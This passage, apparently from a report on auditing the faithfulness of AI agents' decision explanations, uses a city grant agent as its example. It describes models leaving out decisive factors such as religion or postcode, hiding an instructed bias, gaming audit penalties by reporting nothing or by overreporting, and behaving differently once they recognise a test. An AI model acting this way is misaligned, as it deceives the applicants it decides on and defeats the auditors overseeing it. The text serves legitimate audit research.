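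The wording of the audit question also matters. When asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct, three language models gave high ratings to 84–89% of explanations and could barely tell useful ones from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weakest of the three scored 0.67, so an auditor who uses a model to judge explanations should first test it on cases with known answers.

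An auditor can also miss a factor when several details reveal the same information. A grant application might contain a postcode, a landline number, the name of a local clinic and a child's school. If the auditor changes only the postcode, the agent could still infer where the applicant lives from the other details and refuse her for it. The auditor should change all of these details together and then each one alone. If only the joint change reverses the decision, a faithful refusal letter should mention the area.

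*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this idea by separating stand-ins for protected traits from legitimate qualifications and changing only the stand-ins. This is difficult when one detail is both. For example, an address may reveal someone's ethnicity and also determine whether they can reach a night shift. A particular name can also have effects unrelated to the group it suggests, so *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each group to separate those effects from the effect of the group.

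Changing an applicant's file can make it describe a person who could not exist. An auditor who lowers the applicant's age to 25 but leaves 30 years of pension payments in the file learns little about how the agent treats real 25-year-olds. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method, which changed one concept at a time, produced medically inconsistent descriptions of breast cancer patients, so they compared real cases that differed in at most two features. When two features differ, though, the auditor can't tell which one mattered.

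A reasonable compromise is to look for patterns among similar real cases, test the likely causes by changing one factor at a time, and have someone who knows the field reject impossible combinations. Automated filters help but are not enough. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to discard factors they could not change cleanly, which removed 42% of the candidate factors. Even so, one of their printed examples gives an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, which is an unlikely combination.

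Some actions can't be repeated. If an agent has already paid a supplier, the auditor can't pay again to see what happens, and the web pages the agent consulted may have changed. The best available check is to replay the agent's run with saved tool results and stop just before the payment. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a similar method, in which the same test ordered for the same patient always gave the same result.

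A replay can fail if changing a factor leads the agent to request a document it didn't request the first time, because no result was saved for that request. Results may also vary for reasons the auditor can't control. One model running on a company's servers gave different actions in 22 of 960 comparisons even with its randomness setting at zero. If nobody saved the inputs or the model, the auditor can still check the facts and rules, but should report that nobody has tested which factors caused the decision.

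### Writing justifications in layers

Developers could make these checks easier by giving each justification four layers. In the boiler case, the audit might find that the applicant would have received the grant if her savings had been below £900 or if she had lived in another postcode.

| Layer | What it would contain | Support for it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short statement | The agent refused the grant because of her savings and postcode | Readers of ClamNL's short proofs mostly found the amount of detail right | Whether applicants read any further |
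| Decisive factors | Changing either factor alone would have been enough | The loan and hotel examples, where readers needed to know how the reasons combined | Whether applicants can act on it |
| What was left out | Information the agent received but the letter does not cite | Rubinstein's guide, which lists its own gaps | Whether people without specialist training use such a list |
| Links to records | The bank statement, the rule and the log | The maze studies, where people caught more errors when checking was easy | Whether applicants or reviewers follow the links |

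The evidence is uneven. The loan and hotel examples were calculations, and a small group of readers gave their opinions of ClamNL's proofs. No experiment described so far has tested the four layers together. Roy and colleagues also leave open whether clearer records help reviewers find and correct errors.

For the second layer, there is some direct evidence on how to get complete reasons from a language model. Arunkumar V asked models to name every rule that caused a refusal. The share of explanations that could lead to a different result rose by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had room to improve. Simply asking what the applicant should change barely helped. In a test of three small models, most responses to that question proposed a specific change, but making that change got the request approved only 17–21% of the time. Developers should therefore test the advice on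 the decision system before sending it to anyone.

The third layer needs the most care, because an agent that leaves the postcode out of its letter may also leave it off the list of omissions. Ordinary software should compile the list by comparing the application with the letter. The list could also include the latest audit result, for example that changing the postcode reversed 20% of decisions. This would tell applicants about an influence that the agent might not report.

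### What auditors do now

Arcuschin and colleagues come closest to the disclosure audit described above. They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions, looking for factors that changed decisions without appearing in the models' reasoning. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Where changing the applicant's religion reversed the decision, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender.

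They also tested the method by instructing a model to apply a bias and hide it. The audit detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and rightly flagged none of the 40 that the model stated openly. This is reassuring, but a bias that a model is told to follow may be easier to find than one it acquired in training.

The method counts an influence as undisclosed only if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of reversed decisions. The city's agent would pass because its citation rate is 35%, even though 39 people received letters that omitted a decisive factor. A fixed threshold helps find the worst cases among hundreds of possible factors, but a regulator learns more from the rate and its interval.

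In medicine, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how stable an agent's actions are, which is a precondition for auditing its explanations, but they didn't test the explanations themselves. The work on coding agents does compare reports with logs, but it reveals less about why an agent chose a particular action.

A more ambitious approach is to train models to report their own lapses, such as a skipped file or a broken rule. One reason for optimism is that *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained to explain its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained to explain the first model's behaviour. But a lapse may be harder to report than ordinary behaviour, especially if admitting it lowers the model's reward.

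Auditors should judge a model's confessions by how many real lapses they reveal and how many false ones they add. When Mehta instructed models to report hints, they reported hints falsely in most trials that had none. The instruction also reduced the models' accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them follow misleading hints 23.7 points more often. Asking for confessions can therefore change the behaviour the auditor is trying to measure.

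Outside evaluators have recently gained more access to AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

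Such access helps evaluators study a company's models. It doesn't give the city's auditor a saved copy of the grant agent or its logs, so the city would have to secure those in its own contract.

### When systems learn the test

An audit can give a model an incentive to report less. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that reports how much each factor mattered, from 0 to 1. An auditor estimates the true figure from a few reruns and penalises the model by the square of the difference between the estimate and the report. If the auditor can check only some factors, the obvious choice is to check those the model reports as important.

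Suppose changing the postcode reverses a decision half the time. A truthful model reports the postcode's importance as 0.5, but an auditor's estimate from three reruns can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the estimate, the truthful model loses 0.083 on average. A model that reports 0 for every factor loses nothing, because the auditor then checks nothing. Adding a bonus for each factor that the model reports and the auditor checks can reward overreporting instead. With a bonus of 0.16, the model gains by giving an irrelevant factor any importance between 0 and 0.4.

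When Zhang and colleagues spelled out the rewards, language models switched almost completely between silence and truthful reporting as the audit rule changed. Training doesn't usually state its rewards explicitly, so the result is better evidence that models can respond to the incentive than that they already do. In either case, an auditor can address the problem with little effort by reserving some checks for factors chosen without regard to what the model reports, so that the model can no longer avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

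A model can also score better on a test of faithfulness without becoming more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava warn that judging models by whether they mention hints could encourage developers to train them to mention hints rather than to give their real reasons. The auditor should therefore keep some factors out of training and test whether the model discloses them.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the decision instead of the explanation. The method removes from the input whatever the model's first explanation doesn't credit, then asks the model to decide again. If the grant letter didn't cite the postcode, the agent would reconsider the application with the postcode removed. The rate at which explanations disclose influential hints becomes 100% by construction, so it is no longer evidence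 that the method works.

The researchers therefore used other measures too. On 100 questions where a planted hint had changed a small Qwen model's answer, the correlation between the factors that mattered and those the model cited rose from 0.27 to 0.87, and the gain in predicting its answers rose from −0.08 to 0.21. But in a grants office, the method could delete something the agent ought to consider, such as a disability that its first letter happened not to mention. And if the school and clinic remained in the file, the agent could still work out the area.

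A score can fall when a system improves. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model to follow its own stated rules. This raised another model's accuracy at predicting its behaviour, without seeing the rules, from 73.0% to 78.5%. If reading the rules raised accuracy to 82% both before and after training, the score, which is the share of prediction errors that the rules remove, would fall from 33% to 16%. An auditor should report accuracy with and without the rules alongside the score.

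All of these tests depend on the agent treating test cases like real ones. OpenAI reports that models sometimes reason about how someone will grade or reward them, and advises reading test results alongside evidence that a model recognises tests. Three hundred near-identical applications arriving on one afternoon would be easy to recognise as a test. The city could instead mix test cases into the ordinary queue over several weeks, without sending out the resulting letters. It should include some unaltered copies of real applications. If the agent refuses 30% of the originals but only 15% of the copies, the test results don't show how it treats real applicants.
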